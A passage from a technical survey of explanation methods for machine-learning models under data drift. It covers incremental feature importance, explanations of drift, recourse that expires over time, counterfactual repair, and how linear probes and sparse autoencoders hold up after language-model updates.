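Rainfall reduces the error by 5 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 4. Temperature reduces the error by 6 if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so its score is 5. The scores sum to 9, which is the total reduction in error, from 15 to 6.

Ten features can be revealed in 3.6 million orders, so SAGE, the method for fixed data sets, samples orders at random. iSAGE draws one random order per observation and reveals that observation's features one at a time, filling in the hidden ones with values from a reservoir. It then smooths each feature's contribution with the same formula as iPFI. The total of the scores shows whether the model as a whole became less accurate, so a developer can tell whether a feature's score fell for that reason or because the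 model relies on it less. iSAGE needs more predictions than iPFI because it usually averages over several sets of filled-in values at every step. Muschalik and colleagues prove that it converges to the true values, but only for a fixed model and unchanging data.

The iSAGE paper also compares iSAGE with recomputing SAGE on a sliding window. The researchers trained six forests in advance, each on a different loan rule, and calculated the scores for each forest. They then built streams that switched at random between the rules, changing the forest at the same moment. With a switch every 2,000 observations on average and a window of 1,000, the mean squared error was 0.038 for iSAGE and 0.462 for the sliding window with the same number of predictions. With 20 times as many predictions, the sliding window's error was still 0.420. With a switch every 10,000 observations, the error was 0.013 for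 iSAGE, 0.080 for the sliding window with the same number of predictions, and 0.078 with 20 times as many.

Extra computation hardly helped because, after a switch, the window still contained observations from the old rule, and the new forest got many of them wrong. iSAGE tests each version of the model only on the observation that has just arrived. However, the window sometimes reached the correct scores sooner, because after 1,000 new observations it contains no old data, while the equivalent iSAGE score still gives old terms a weight of 14%.

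In another test, Muschalik and colleagues simulated 29 pressure sensors in a water network and trained a neural network to reproduce their readings. When a sensor failed, its iSAGE score stood out clearly. This use needs no separate outcome data because the readings are the targets.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

iPFI can replace a feature's value with one that doesn't fit the other features, so a weather forecaster may be tested on a snowy day at 30 °C, which will never occur. iSAGE can either do the same or draw replacement values that fit the other features. To preserve correlations, it trains a small decision tree for each feature to predict that feature from the others, then takes replacement values from past observations in the same leaf of the tree.

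Whether correlations are broken or kept can change which features appear important. In the loan task above, applicants with salaries above $75,000 receive no commission, while the others receive between $10,000 and $75,000. The rule for class A doesn't involve commission, but the adaptive random forest that Muschalik and colleagues trained on this stream learned to use commission as a clue to salary. Commission received a substantial importance score when correlations were broken but almost none when they were kept, because salary already contains the relevant information.

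Fumagalli and colleagues describe a continuing debate over which approach is right, and cite the view that it depends on the application. Breaking correlations seems better for documenting what a model relies on. If the commission field went blank, the forest's predictions could suffer, and nobody could have foreseen this from a score near zero. Keeping correlations is better for deciding which data are worth collecting, since commission adds no information beyond salary. But on a stream, the extra trees this requires also have to adapt to drift, and until they do, the replacement values may fit relations that no longer hold.

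Software for fixed data sets offers the same choice. For example, *xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package that computes SAGE both ways.

### Curves instead of scores

Unlike an importance score, a partial dependence curve shows the direction of a feature's effect. For each value v of feature j, it gives the average prediction if every observation had that value:

PD_j(v) = E[f(X_1, …, v, …, X_d)]

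For the bike forecaster, the curve for temperature might rise up to 28 degrees and then fall. For each new observation, iPDP sets feature j to, say, 20 evenly spaced values in turn, runs the current model on each, and blends the resulting curve into the existing one with weight a. The 20 values shift to cover the feature's current range. Unlike iPFI, iPDP doesn't need outcomes, so it also works when they arrive late or never.

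Muschalik and colleagues tested iPDP on an artificial stream in which one feature's coefficient changed from 1 to −0.5 and its mean from 100 to 200 after 20,000 observations. The iPFI scores showed that a change had occurred. The iPDP curve showed that the feature's effect had gone from positive to negative and that its values had moved to a new range. On *elec2*, the curve for *vicprice* was flat at first because the feature was always zero. It then became U-shaped, and later closer to a straight line over a wider range of prices.

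They prove that the expected curve is a weighted average of the curves of past versions, with more weight on recent ones. Soon after a change, it may therefore not match any version of the model. Suppose the effect of temperature suddenly reverses from one more bike per degree to one fewer. At a = 0.001, the smoothed curve would be roughly flat about 700 observations later, as if temperature didn't matter, although every version relied on it. A developer who needs to know what the current version does should compute a fresh curve from that version alone.

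### Tests and extensions since 2024

In 2024 the same group showed that iPFI, iSAGE and iPDP all follow one scheme, which can turn any explanation that averages over observations into an incremental one. Muschalik and colleagues suggest extending the scheme to interactions between features, which none of the three methods measures separately.

The first industrial uses are small. Paupério, Risca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams*, monitored a loom with a model that flags unusual readings without using outcome data. They ran iPDP on nine features and scored each feature's importance by how far the curves for single observations strayed from the smoothed curve. The anomaly score alone was little help in deciding what to do. But the importance of three electrical features changed with the raw material and spiked on four other occasions,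 for which the curves suggested causes such as motor stress. They present the results as preliminary, with no confirmed faults to check them against, and warn that the curves can mislead where data are sparse.

Feature importance doesn't always change when the data change. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) studied a model of flue gas at an industrial plant using SHAP, another method based on Shapley values. The order of the features stayed nearly the same after several kinds of model update, even though both the data and the concept had drifted. The paper takes this as a sign that the importance analysis is accurate and the models are stable, but that doesn't follow, because the order can stay the same while the features' effects reverse or change shape. The result does suggest that a ranking can sometimes stay the same through many model versions, even if the scores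 behind it change.

All these methods also face a more basic objection. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning in Delayed Label Environments* (2024), a study of fraud detection, points out that explaining a black-box model from outside can be unreliable even when the model is fixed, and that incremental versions of these explanation methods inherit the problem. Some researchers therefore prefer models that people can read directly. iPFI and iSAGE also have a practical limit in fraud detection. Their scores can't reflect a payment until the bank learns whether it was fraudulent, which may take weeks.

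None of these studies tested whether a stream of importance scores helps the people who use a changing model understand it better. Fumagalli and colleagues called for such tests in 2022, and in August 2026 Stefanowski still described incremental explanation methods as preliminary.

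## Explaining a change in the data or in the model

A drift detector gives the date of a change and sometimes its size. The bike-share operator also needs to know what changed and how, for example that commuters near the new metro line no longer take bikes on weekdays. A 2024 survey by Hinder and colleagues distinguishes this kind of explanation from locating drift, or finding the observations it affects. Locating drift is sometimes not enough. For example, a degrading sensor distorts every later observation, so a list of affected observations would contain all of them.

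The change to explain may be in the data or in the model's behaviour, and either can happen without the other. In the earlier example of a rainy spring, the data change, but the retrained forecaster may give the same forecast as the old one for every input.

Conversely, a model can change when demand for bikes does not. Suppose riders take 30 bikes from a station near a stadium on four Saturdays out of five and 80 on the fifth, when there is a match, and the forecaster has no input for matches. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the mean, 40, so a van comes every Saturday. If the operator switches to absolute error, the retrained model will forecast the median, 30, and the van will stop coming.

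### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

To explain a change in the data alone, the operator doesn't need the forecaster. Hinder and colleagues proposed in 2023 to train a separate model for the purpose. The input is a set of dated observations, and the steps are:

1. Label each observation "before" or "after" the change.
2. Train a classifier to predict this label from the observation.
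3. Explain the classifier with any ordinary method, such as feature importance or counterfactuals.

The classifier can do better than guessing only if the data have changed, and the features it then relies on show what is different. An earlier method of this kind, *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020), described drift through characteristic examples but needed well-defined change points.

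The operator would have to include the ride counts, because a new metro line changes P(Y|X) and may leave the inputs unchanged. It should also compare September with the previous September. Otherwise the classifier could tell the periods apart by temperature, and the explanation would only reflect the change from spring to summer.

### Comparing importance scores before and after a drift

The 2022 method of Muschalik and colleagues starts from a model that learns from a stream. It works as follows:

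1. Wait until ADWIN, a detector that compares a model's recent accuracy with its earlier accuracy, signals a change.
2. Collect the next few hundred observations while the model continues to learn.
3. Measure the average gap between the predictions of the old and new versions, and stop if it is small.
4. Compute the new version's permutation importance on the new observations, and subtract the old version's scores on the old observations.

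The output is one difference per feature. In the main experiment, the model classified objects by size, colour and shape. At first class 1 contained the small red objects, and later it contained the medium and large objects of any colour. The two rules disagree about 21 of the 27 possible objects, or 78%, and the measured disagreement was also about 78%. Over 100 runs with a nearest-neighbour classifier, the importance of size rose from 0.15 to 0.44 on average and that of colour fell from 0.15 to 0. These scores are correct, but they don't show that small objects used to belong to class 1 and no longer do.

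A second experiment repeated the switch from salary to education used in the iPFI test on loan applications. The importance of age rose, although its role in the rule stayed the same. Muschalik and colleagues warn that a feature's importance can change because of other features, and advise caution unless the model is accurate.

The method also mixes the two kinds of change, because it compares an old model on old data with a new model on new data. An operator that has kept the old version can separate them by scoring it on the new data too. Take the earlier example where y = x1 + x2, both features have a variance of 1, and the retrained model is always exactly right. The importance of x2 under squared error is then:

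| What happens | Old version, old data | Old version, new data | New version, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of x2 reverses | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The variance of x2 rises to 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

When the effect reverses, x2 makes the old version's predictions worse, so shuffling it lowers the squared error from 4 to 2. Only the middle score shows this. When the variance rises, the whole increase comes from the data.

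### Comparing typical examples

Some people find examples easier to understand than scores. A prototype is a real observation that stands for many similar ones. In *Explaining Data Changes with Prototypes*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) start from a random forest and the data it classifies. They choose a small set of prototypes before a change and another after it, then compare the two sets.

The choice of prototypes depends on what counts as similar. The slides *Explainable AI* (Karolczak, 2025) illustrate a distance based on the forest's trees. If two observations end up in the same leaf in one tree out of three, the distance between them is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Good prototypes are close to the observations they represent.

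Karolczak and Stefanowski propose three measures for comparing the sets: mean minimal distance, mean centroid displacement (how far the centre of the prototypes moves) and prototype reassignment impact. They also built a drift detector based on prototypes, RACE-P, and found it competitive with two standard detectors, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley. According to Stefanowski, plotting the prototypes' features alongside these measures can help to find which features are behind the drift. In the bike-share city, the typical day with a van at the harbour might change from a dry Tuesday to a dry Saturday after the metro opens, which would suggest that commuters have stopped using the bikes.

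With a distance like this one, prototypes can move because the data changed or because retraining changed which observations count as similar. The operator could isolate the effect of the data by using one forest to choose prototypes from both periods, and the effect of the model by using each forest to choose prototypes from the same data.

### Following groups of counterfactuals

To track group counterfactuals in the experiments described earlier, Stępka and Stefanowski took a classifier before and after retraining, with data from both periods, and followed four steps:

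1. Find a counterfactual for every observation.
2. Merge observations that lie close together and need changes in similar directions, until only a few groups per class remain.
3. Do this for both periods, and pair each old group with the nearest new one.
4. Compare the positions of the paired groups and the changes they need.

The output shows which groups moved, vanished or now need a different change to flip their prediction.

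In the experiment where two clusters swapped labels, the average position of class 0 moved from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.5). It could have moved the same way if the clusters had shifted. The counterfactuals helped to identify a swap, because they reversed direction and the groups had swapped classes. Comparing the average position of all observations before and after would also have suggested a swap, with less computation. If the classes are of equal size, that average was (0.5, 0.5) both times, so there is no sign that the inputs moved.

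Stępka and Stefanowski found that their original method of generating counterfactuals gave very different groups when only the random seed changed. They replaced it with one that favours regions with plenty of data. Users of such a method may mistake chance differences for drift unless they first run it with several seeds.

### Detectors that name the responsible features

Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, combine detection and explanation in a method called TRIPODD. It takes a model and two windows of observations with known outcomes, one old and one new. The model stays fixed. For any set S of features, let R^S be the model's average loss when all features outside S are set to zero. Adding feature k to the set then reduces the loss by R^S − R^(S∪{k}). TRIPODD computes this benefit in the old window (p) and the new one (q), and takes the largest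 difference over the sets:

d_k = max_S |(R_p^S − R_p^(S∪{k})) − (R_q^S − R_q^(S∪{k}))|

To see how large d_k could be by chance, TRIPODD mixes the two windows and draws random pairs of samples from the mixture 100 times. If any feature exceeds its threshold, it signals drift and gives the features above their thresholds as the explanation. With many features, it samples the sets instead of trying them all.

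This works well when the effect of x2 reverses. Knowing x2 alone used to lower the old model's squared error from 2 to 1 and now raises it from 2 to 5, so d_k is 4. The benefit of x1 is 1 in both periods, so TRIPODD would identify only x2.

Panda and colleagues tested TRIPODD on a rule that changed from "exactly one of x1 and x2, or x3" to "x1 or x3". TRIPODD identified the right features, while two methods that use only the inputs found none of them. It also detected every drift in seven of eight artificial streams, though in the worst case only 40% of its alarms were correct. In a case study with emails, the data switched from a reader interested in space to one interested in medicine. TRIPODD picked out words from both subjects, but one of the other methods picked words about baseball.

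Panda and colleagues want to avoid alarms about harmless changes in the inputs, but their definition doesn't guarantee this. If the variance of x2 rises from 1 to 4 while y remains x1 + x2, the model is still exactly right. But the benefit of knowing x2 alone also rises from 1 to 4, so with enough data TRIPODD would signal drift and retrain the model unnecessarily.

### Looking for the cause

Suppose the operator's software uses the reading from an outdoor thermometer to set the day's fare discount, the number of repair staff and the charging time for electric bikes. Employees sometimes adjust all three by hand. One day the thermometer starts to read five degrees too high.

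| Variable | Average before | Average after | Before, on days with a reading of 20 | After, on days with a reading of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, degrees | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Discount, cents | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Repair staff | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Charging time, hours | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A test that checks one variable at a time flags all four. But for any given reading, the other three variables behave as they did before. If r is the reading and a, b and c are the others, then

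P_t(r, a, b, c) = P_t(r) P(a|r) P(b|r) P(c|r)

Only the first factor depends on the date t, so replacing the thermometer would bring all four variables back to normal.

Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, look for such variables automatically. They add time to the data as a variable and assume that nothing causes it. They then estimate a causal graph with the PC algorithm, which decides whether to connect two variables by testing whether they stay dependent when others are held fixed. The core of the explanation is the variables that time directly affects, here the reading. The output also includes the other direct and indirect causes of these variables. They prove that, if the graph is right, the direct effects of time are the smallest set of variables whose behaviour has to change to undo the drift.

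An earlier method divides a drop in a model's performance among the distributions that changed. *What is different between these datasets?* (2024) points out that it requires a causal graph or extensive prior knowledge, which many users don't have. Estimating the graph from data avoids this requirement but still relies on assumptions, and the explanation can go wrong if they fail:

- **The cause must be in the data.** If nobody recorded the thermometer's reading, time would appear to act directly on the discount, the staff and the charging time, and the method would name all three.
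- **The data must distinguish a fault from a real change.** A warm spring also raises the reading. The operator needs a separate record of the air temperature to see that the thermometer now reads higher for the same weather.
- **The variables must not duplicate each other.** If the software also stores the reading in Fahrenheit, the data cannot show which of the two time acts on.
- **The arrows must point the right way.** If the graph wrongly has staffing as a cause of the reading, the operator may change the number of staff and achieve nothing.

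Komnick and colleagues tested the method on data simulated from two real data sets, with ten runs for each kind of drift. When more women went into technical jobs, the method identified occupation as a direct effect of time in nine runs. When inflation raised three monetary variables, it identified all three in eight runs and only two in the rest. When girls joined a school support programme, it correctly identified only school support in all ten runs.

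It did so even though the PC algorithm recovered the rest of the graph badly. On the original data, without drift, the algorithm got 19 of 38 arrows right for the census data and only 8 of 26 for the school data, where it reversed 16. Naming the direct effects of time requires only the part of the graph next to time, so the core explanation can still be correct despite these errors. The list of upstream causes is much less trustworthy. The simulations also suit the method, because the researchers created each drift by changing how particular variables depend on their causes, which is the kind of change the method is meant to detect.

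Causal and correlational methods are closer than the thermometer example suggests. As Komnick and colleagues note, even simple feature selection gives nearly causal explanations. In that example, a classifier given all four variables needs only the thermometer reading to tell old days from new ones. Most of the false leads come from testing each variable separately.

### Stable attributions on changing data

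Many developers monitor local attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) tested whether these scores respond to drift. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five data sets, then added noise to the test inputs without retraining the models. They averaged the attributions from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, and compared the most important features before and after adding the noise.

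On artificial data, noise reduced a forest's AUC from 95% to 85%, but its five most important features and their order did not change. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) In other cases, attributions did change. When a forest's AUC on crime data fell from 90% to 81%, only one of its top three features stayed in the top three.

In another test, Zafar and colleagues disturbed age and race in COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group, while accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the disturbance, so an auditor who relied on stable attributions could easily have missed the harm.

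But the attributions weren't wrong. The model had not changed, and attributions describe what a model relies on, not whether its predictions are correct. Discovering the harm requires comparing error rates between groups, which requires true outcomes. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring system can't do this in live use, since it is designed for when outcomes are missing.

Their system adds a small decision tree that imitates the whole model, fitted once to the original inputs and again to the noisy ones. This was more sensitive to noise than TreeSHAP. With one kind of noise on a consumer survey, TreeSHAP's top five features for the forest stayed the same, while the two trees shared only two of their top five. However, the forest's AUC stayed at 87%, so the trees changed in response to noise that did no measurable harm. Small trees can also change when they are refitted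 to data that hasn't drifted, and fitting two of them to different samples of clean data would have shown by how much. The system raised an alarm in all 22 settings, but all 22 contained drift, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Zafar and colleagues leave tests of this to future work.

### Judging an explanation when the true cause is unknown

Researchers can check an explanation against the true cause when they created the change themselves. Data simulated from real records, as in the causal experiments, are more realistic than clusters of artificial points. But tests on either kind of data still favour methods designed for the kind of change the researchers chose to create.

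Panda and colleagues also use a measure that doesn't require knowing the true cause. They replace the features a method names with their average values and check how much of the old model's loss of accuracy disappears. In one test, the rule changed from "x1 and x2" to "x1 and x3". All three methods scored 60%, although one had found only half of the responsible features, probably because the old model ignored x3, so replacing it made no difference. Methods score well on this measure by finding features that the old model uses, which may not be the ones that changed in the world.

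On real data, the operator could apply a method to two periods in which it believes nothing changed, and count how often the method finds an explanation anyway. It could also test the method on events with a known date and cause, such as the replacement of a thermometer. A causal explanation allows a stronger test, because it predicts what will happen if someone acts on it. If the operator replaces the thermometer and the staffing returns to normal but the discount does not, something else must have changed too. Nobody can test the effect of the metro this way, because the city won't close the line for an experiment.

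An accurate explanation may still not help users. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of papers on explanation methods mentioned that explanations serve users, but most had not tested them with users. In a useful test for drift, researchers would show operators a change whose cause the researchers already know, and measure whether operators find that cause sooner with the explanation than with simple charts of the data.

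## How long an explanation stays true

Suppose that in May the bike-share operator puts up a poster at the harbour listing the forecaster's three most important inputs in order: temperature, rainfall and the weekday. In September the poster is unchanged, but f_260 relies mostly on the weekday. The explanation has kept its stability, meaning that it looks the same as before, but lost its fidelity to the model. An explanation can also change and remain faithful, as Stępka and Stefanowski's counterfactuals did when they correctly reversed direction.

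Stability is easier to measure than fidelity, because it takes only two explanations and a way to compare them. Measuring fidelity requires running the model, for example by altering the inputs listed in an explanation and checking how much the output changes.

### Feature attributions in a fraud detector

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured both properties on 590,540 card transactions from a public fraud data set. Ozechi sorted the transactions by time, used the first 60% for training and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 each.

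To find out what kind of drift the data contained, Ozechi first compared the training period with each window on each of 376 inputs. The comparison used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Depending on the window, 54% to 70% of the inputs had shifted significantly.

Ozechi then ran two tests for a change in P(Y|X). In the first, a random forest was trained to detect fraud using data from the training period, and its accuracy did not fall significantly in any later window. In the second, a classifier was trained to distinguish training-period transactions from later ones, first using the inputs alone and then with the fraud label added. If fraud had become more or less likely for the same inputs, adding the label should have improved accuracy, but it was 68% to 70% either way.

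Ozechi concludes that the inputs shifted but their relation to fraud did not. However, the second test could easily have missed a change in that relation. Only about 4% of the transactions are fraudulent, so even if the label had let the classifier date every fraudulent transaction correctly, its accuracy would have risen by little more than one percentage point.

The explained model was an isolation forest, which detects unusual transactions without using fraud labels. Each tree splits the data at random, and a transaction gets a high anomaly score if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a transaction through each tree and credits the input used at each split with the ratio of training examples before and after the split. A split that narrows the transaction's group from 1,000 examples to 10 counts 100, and one that narrows it from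 1,000 to 500 counts 2.

To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked inputs with their median values from the training period and measured the percentage change in the anomaly score. To check the method, Ozechi also replaced randomly chosen inputs. Replacing the single highest-ranked input changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing a random one, so the rankings carry information about the model.

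The most useful comparison applies to a bank that updates its detector but keeps using explanations from the old one. For each window, Ozechi retrained the forest on all the data up to that window. Ozechi then tested the retrained forest twice, once replacing the top five inputs from its own explanation and once replacing the top five from the original forest's explanation.

| Window | Fraud rate | Inputs that had shifted | Score change, fresh explanation | Score change, old explanation | Old as a share of fresh |
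|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 54% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 70% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 61% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 65% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.72 |

The old explanations had about three quarters of the effect of the fresh ones. They were still much better than five random inputs, which changed the score by only about 0.2%.

The gap did not widen over the four windows, and Ozechi treats it as a constant effect of using an older explanation. But one would also expect a constant gap if much of it came from chance, because two isolation forests trained on the same data split that data differently. To check, one could train a second forest on the original data with a different random seed and test the first forest's explanations on the second forest.

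The original forest's ranking of inputs changed little from one window to the next, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 (1 means the same order). Someone who monitored only the rankings would not have known that they were missing a quarter of the effect on the forest now in use.

The original forest's explanations also became less faithful to the forest itself. Replacing its top five inputs changed its score by 3.5% in the first window and 3.2% in the fourth, a relative fall of 9%. This is weaker evidence than the table because the two windows contain different transactions. By the fourth window, importance was also spread over slightly more inputs, so any list of five would have covered less of it.

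These results come from one data set, one type of detector and one explanation method. The reason detection got worse is also uncertain. The original forest's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the retrained forests' scores fell too. Ozechi attributes this to the shift in the inputs. That is possible, because an isolation forest can find fraud only while fraud looks unusual, and ordinary transactions may have become more unusual themselves. A lower fraud rate also reduces F1, but the rate recovered in the last window and detection didn't. The tests might also have missed a change in P(Y|X).

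Ozechi argues that monitoring detection cannot reveal a loss of fidelity. This may be true in general, but in this experiment both fell together.

### Why someone can follow old advice and still be refused

When a lender refuses a loan, a counterfactual explanation can double as advice, such as "save 2,000 more and you will get the loan." Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse. It takes time to follow and may no longer work once the applicant has followed it. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), the first study of how model updates affect recourse, proves a trade-off in which an update is more likely to invalidate advice that takes less effort to follow. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) still describes the effect of time on recourse as understudied.

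The most obvious cause of a second refusal is that the lender has retrained its model, as with the two decision trees that required slightly different capital gains. But a second refusal can also happen when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a lender approves anyone with savings of at least 10,000. Alice has 8,000, and rising living costs reduce her savings by 100 a month. The lender advises her to put aside another 2,000, which takes her a year. She then has 8,000 + 2,000 − 1,200 = 8,800, and the lender refuses her again. If the lender had asked for an extra 1,000 as a safety margin, the advice would have worked only if she had finished saving within ten months.

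De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, prove more generally that for any fixed safety margin, some trend and delay make the advice fail. They add that the lender can't solve the problem by computing new advice when Alice reapplies, because the new advice would also take time to follow and might expire too.

Their own method forecasts how a person's circumstances will change and looks for advice that will work at a chosen future time. They tested it on three real data sets with artificial trends added. On the loan data, advice from standard methods worked for 78% to 92% of people at time step 50, but for only 7% to 39% at step 100. Advice from the forecasting method worked for 72% at step 100, though results varied a lot between runs. On census data, one standard method did as well as the forecasting method. On criminal-justice records, one standard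 method did better by step 100, because the forecast had underestimated the trend.

Advice can also fail because other people compete for the same places. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four applicants for two places, where an applicant needs a score of 0.51 to get in. The two rejected applicants receive advice on how to reach 0.51, and both follow it. In the next round there are again two places, but a newcomer with a higher score takes one, so only one of the two who followed the advice can get in.

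Finally, the advice may change the data the lender uses to retrain its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls a recourse method performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts people who followed the method's advice, no matter how much of the new training data comes from them. The advice to buy Oxford shoes, from the earlier lender example, would fail this test.

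### Repairing counterfactuals as a model changes

A developer could try to keep old advice up to date. Kostrzewa and colleagues first measured how quickly counterfactuals become invalid when a classifier learns from every observation. They used three artificial streams in which the boundary between two classes moves gradually. In one of them, Rotating Hyperplane, the boundary rotates. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree that adapts to drift on 1,000 observations, generated counterfactuals, and then let both classifiers learn from 2,000 more.

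The counterfactuals came from RobX, a method meant to produce explanations that stay valid after retraining. It places counterfactuals where small changes to the input hardly affect the prediction. But by the end of the Rotating Hyperplane stream, only 29% were still valid for the logistic regression and 35% for the tree. On the second stream, 71% to 75% stayed valid, and on the third, where the drift was milder, almost all did.

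To repair a counterfactual x', the developer also has to keep the original case x_0. After every ten observations, the method checks whether the current model gives x' the desired class with a probability of at least 0.6. If it doesn't, x' moves a small step:

x' ← x' + 0.05 d, where d = (2û + r̂) / ‖2û + r̂‖

Here r̂ is the direction from x' back to x_0, and û is a correction towards the desired class. Both have length 1. One variant finds û from recent observations of the desired class near x'. The other tries small random changes to x' and estimates which direction raises the probability of that class.

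For example, suppose there are two features, with the original case at (0.2, 0.5) and the counterfactual at (0.6, 0.5). The pull back is r̂ = (−1, 0). If the correction is û = (0, 1), the sum 2û + r̂ is (−1, 2), and a step of length 0.05 in that direction takes the counterfactual to about (0.578, 0.545). The counterfactual has moved towards the desired class and slightly closer to the original case.

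The correction needs more weight than the pull because the boundary often moves away from the original case. The correction and the pull then point in opposite directions, and with equal weights they could cancel out. In the experiments, equal weights left 15% of counterfactuals invalid with one variant and 21% with the other, compared with less than 1% when the correction had a weight of 2. If the model later gives the original case the desired class, the method drops the counterfactual because the person no longer needs to change anything.

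At the end of the streams, between 95% and 100% of the repaired counterfactuals were valid. Kostrzewa and colleagues compared them with new ones generated from scratch for the final model:

| | Valid | Nearby recent observations in the desired class | Distance from the original case |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobX, never updated | 29–100% | 31–99% | 0.49–0.67 |
| RobX, repaired | 95–100% | 83–100% | 0.51–0.65 |
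| Regenerated by two simple methods | 100% | 29–74% | 0.22–0.39 |
| Regenerated by RobX | 89–100% | 78–100% | 0.50–0.69 |

The simple methods produced counterfactuals that required much smaller changes but often lay among cases of the wrong class, so they would probably not stay valid as long. The repaired counterfactuals were about as good as new ones from RobX.

Repair was also faster than RobX. On two of the streams, 200 rounds of repair took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds, while running RobX once took 6.7 to 8.4 seconds. But the simplest method, which returns the nearest known case of the desired class, took 0.05 seconds for eight rounds, so it could have regenerated every counterfactual 200 times in less than 1.5 seconds. Repair therefore saves computation only if the original generator is slow.

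A repaired counterfactual gives the person new advice, so if the lender's system raises Alice's target after she has saved half of the 2,000, someone has to tell her. The repair also pulls the counterfactual back towards her savings when she applied, although the best advice may now depend on what she has already done. Kostrzewa and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept because the data streams were artificial, had few features and drifted only gradually.

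### Why surviving one retraining is not enough

RobX counterfactuals almost always remained valid in a later benchmark. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four data sets and tested them on models changed in eight ways, such as retraining on a new sample, starting from a different random seed or changing the network's size. For each kind of change on each data set, at least 99.4% of the RobX counterfactuals remained valid on average.

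Some other methods produced explanations that stayed valid only under the kind of change the methods were designed for. One method, APΔS, gives a guarantee against small random changes to a network's parameters. On breast-cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining with a different random seed. The small parameter changes altered 1% of the models' predictions on average, compared with about 5% for retraining on a new sample.

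RobX can keep over 99% of its counterfactuals valid in one study and 29% in another because the models changed in different ways. In the benchmark, nearly all the changed models learned from data similar to the original, so their decision boundaries were scattered around the original one. Under drift, each update can move the boundary further in the same direction.

Suppose a counterfactual for the harbour station leads to a forecast of 44 bikes, four above the minimum for a van. If each night's retraining gives a forecast between 43 and 45, the van will always come. If drift instead lowers the forecast by 0.1 bikes every night, no single update does noticeable harm, but after 41 nights the forecast is 39.9 and the counterfactual fails.

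Formal guarantees have the same limitation. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) offers counterfactuals guaranteed to stay valid under a model change of a given size. If each update can change the model by up to δ, n updates can change it by up to nδ, so a guarantee for changes of size δ may cover only the first update.

A developer could require a margin large enough to cover a year of updates, but people would then have to make bigger changes. On a set of home-equity credit applications in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, counterfactuals from a standard method required an average change of 0.44 (in units of each feature's typical spread), and 52% of them stayed valid. Those from RobX required an average change of 0.96, and practically all stayed valid.

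### Probes and sparse autoencoders after an update

Developers of language models also use explanation tools that depend on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations at one layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into a large set of features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many have a meaning people can recognise.

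Both are fitted to one version of a model, so a developer needs to know whether they still work on the next. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor had learned to follow instructions, and the other had learned to reason by training on texts written by a stronger model. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

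The probes still worked even though the representation they were built on was unstable. A probe scores a request by how far its activations lie along one fixed direction. If the gap between the two groups of requests rotates by 30 degrees, 87% of it (cos 30°) still lies along the old direction, which can easily be enough to tell the groups apart. In the models that had learned to reason, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the gap, more than would be expected from the rotation alone.

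The probes' faults also carried over. On a second test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language. Even if a probe performs as well after an update as before, it may never have measured exactly what its name suggests.

Sparse autoencoders seem to be more sensitive. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four separate tasks and compared each copy with the original. The activations hardly changed direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 (1 means the same direction). But when Chopra passed them through an autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity of the resulting features fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer.

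Chopra takes this as evidence of a real change in what the model represents. Some of the drop may come from the autoencoder's thresholds, because a feature below its threshold counts as zero and a slight change in activations can switch it on or off. Testing random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the thresholds.

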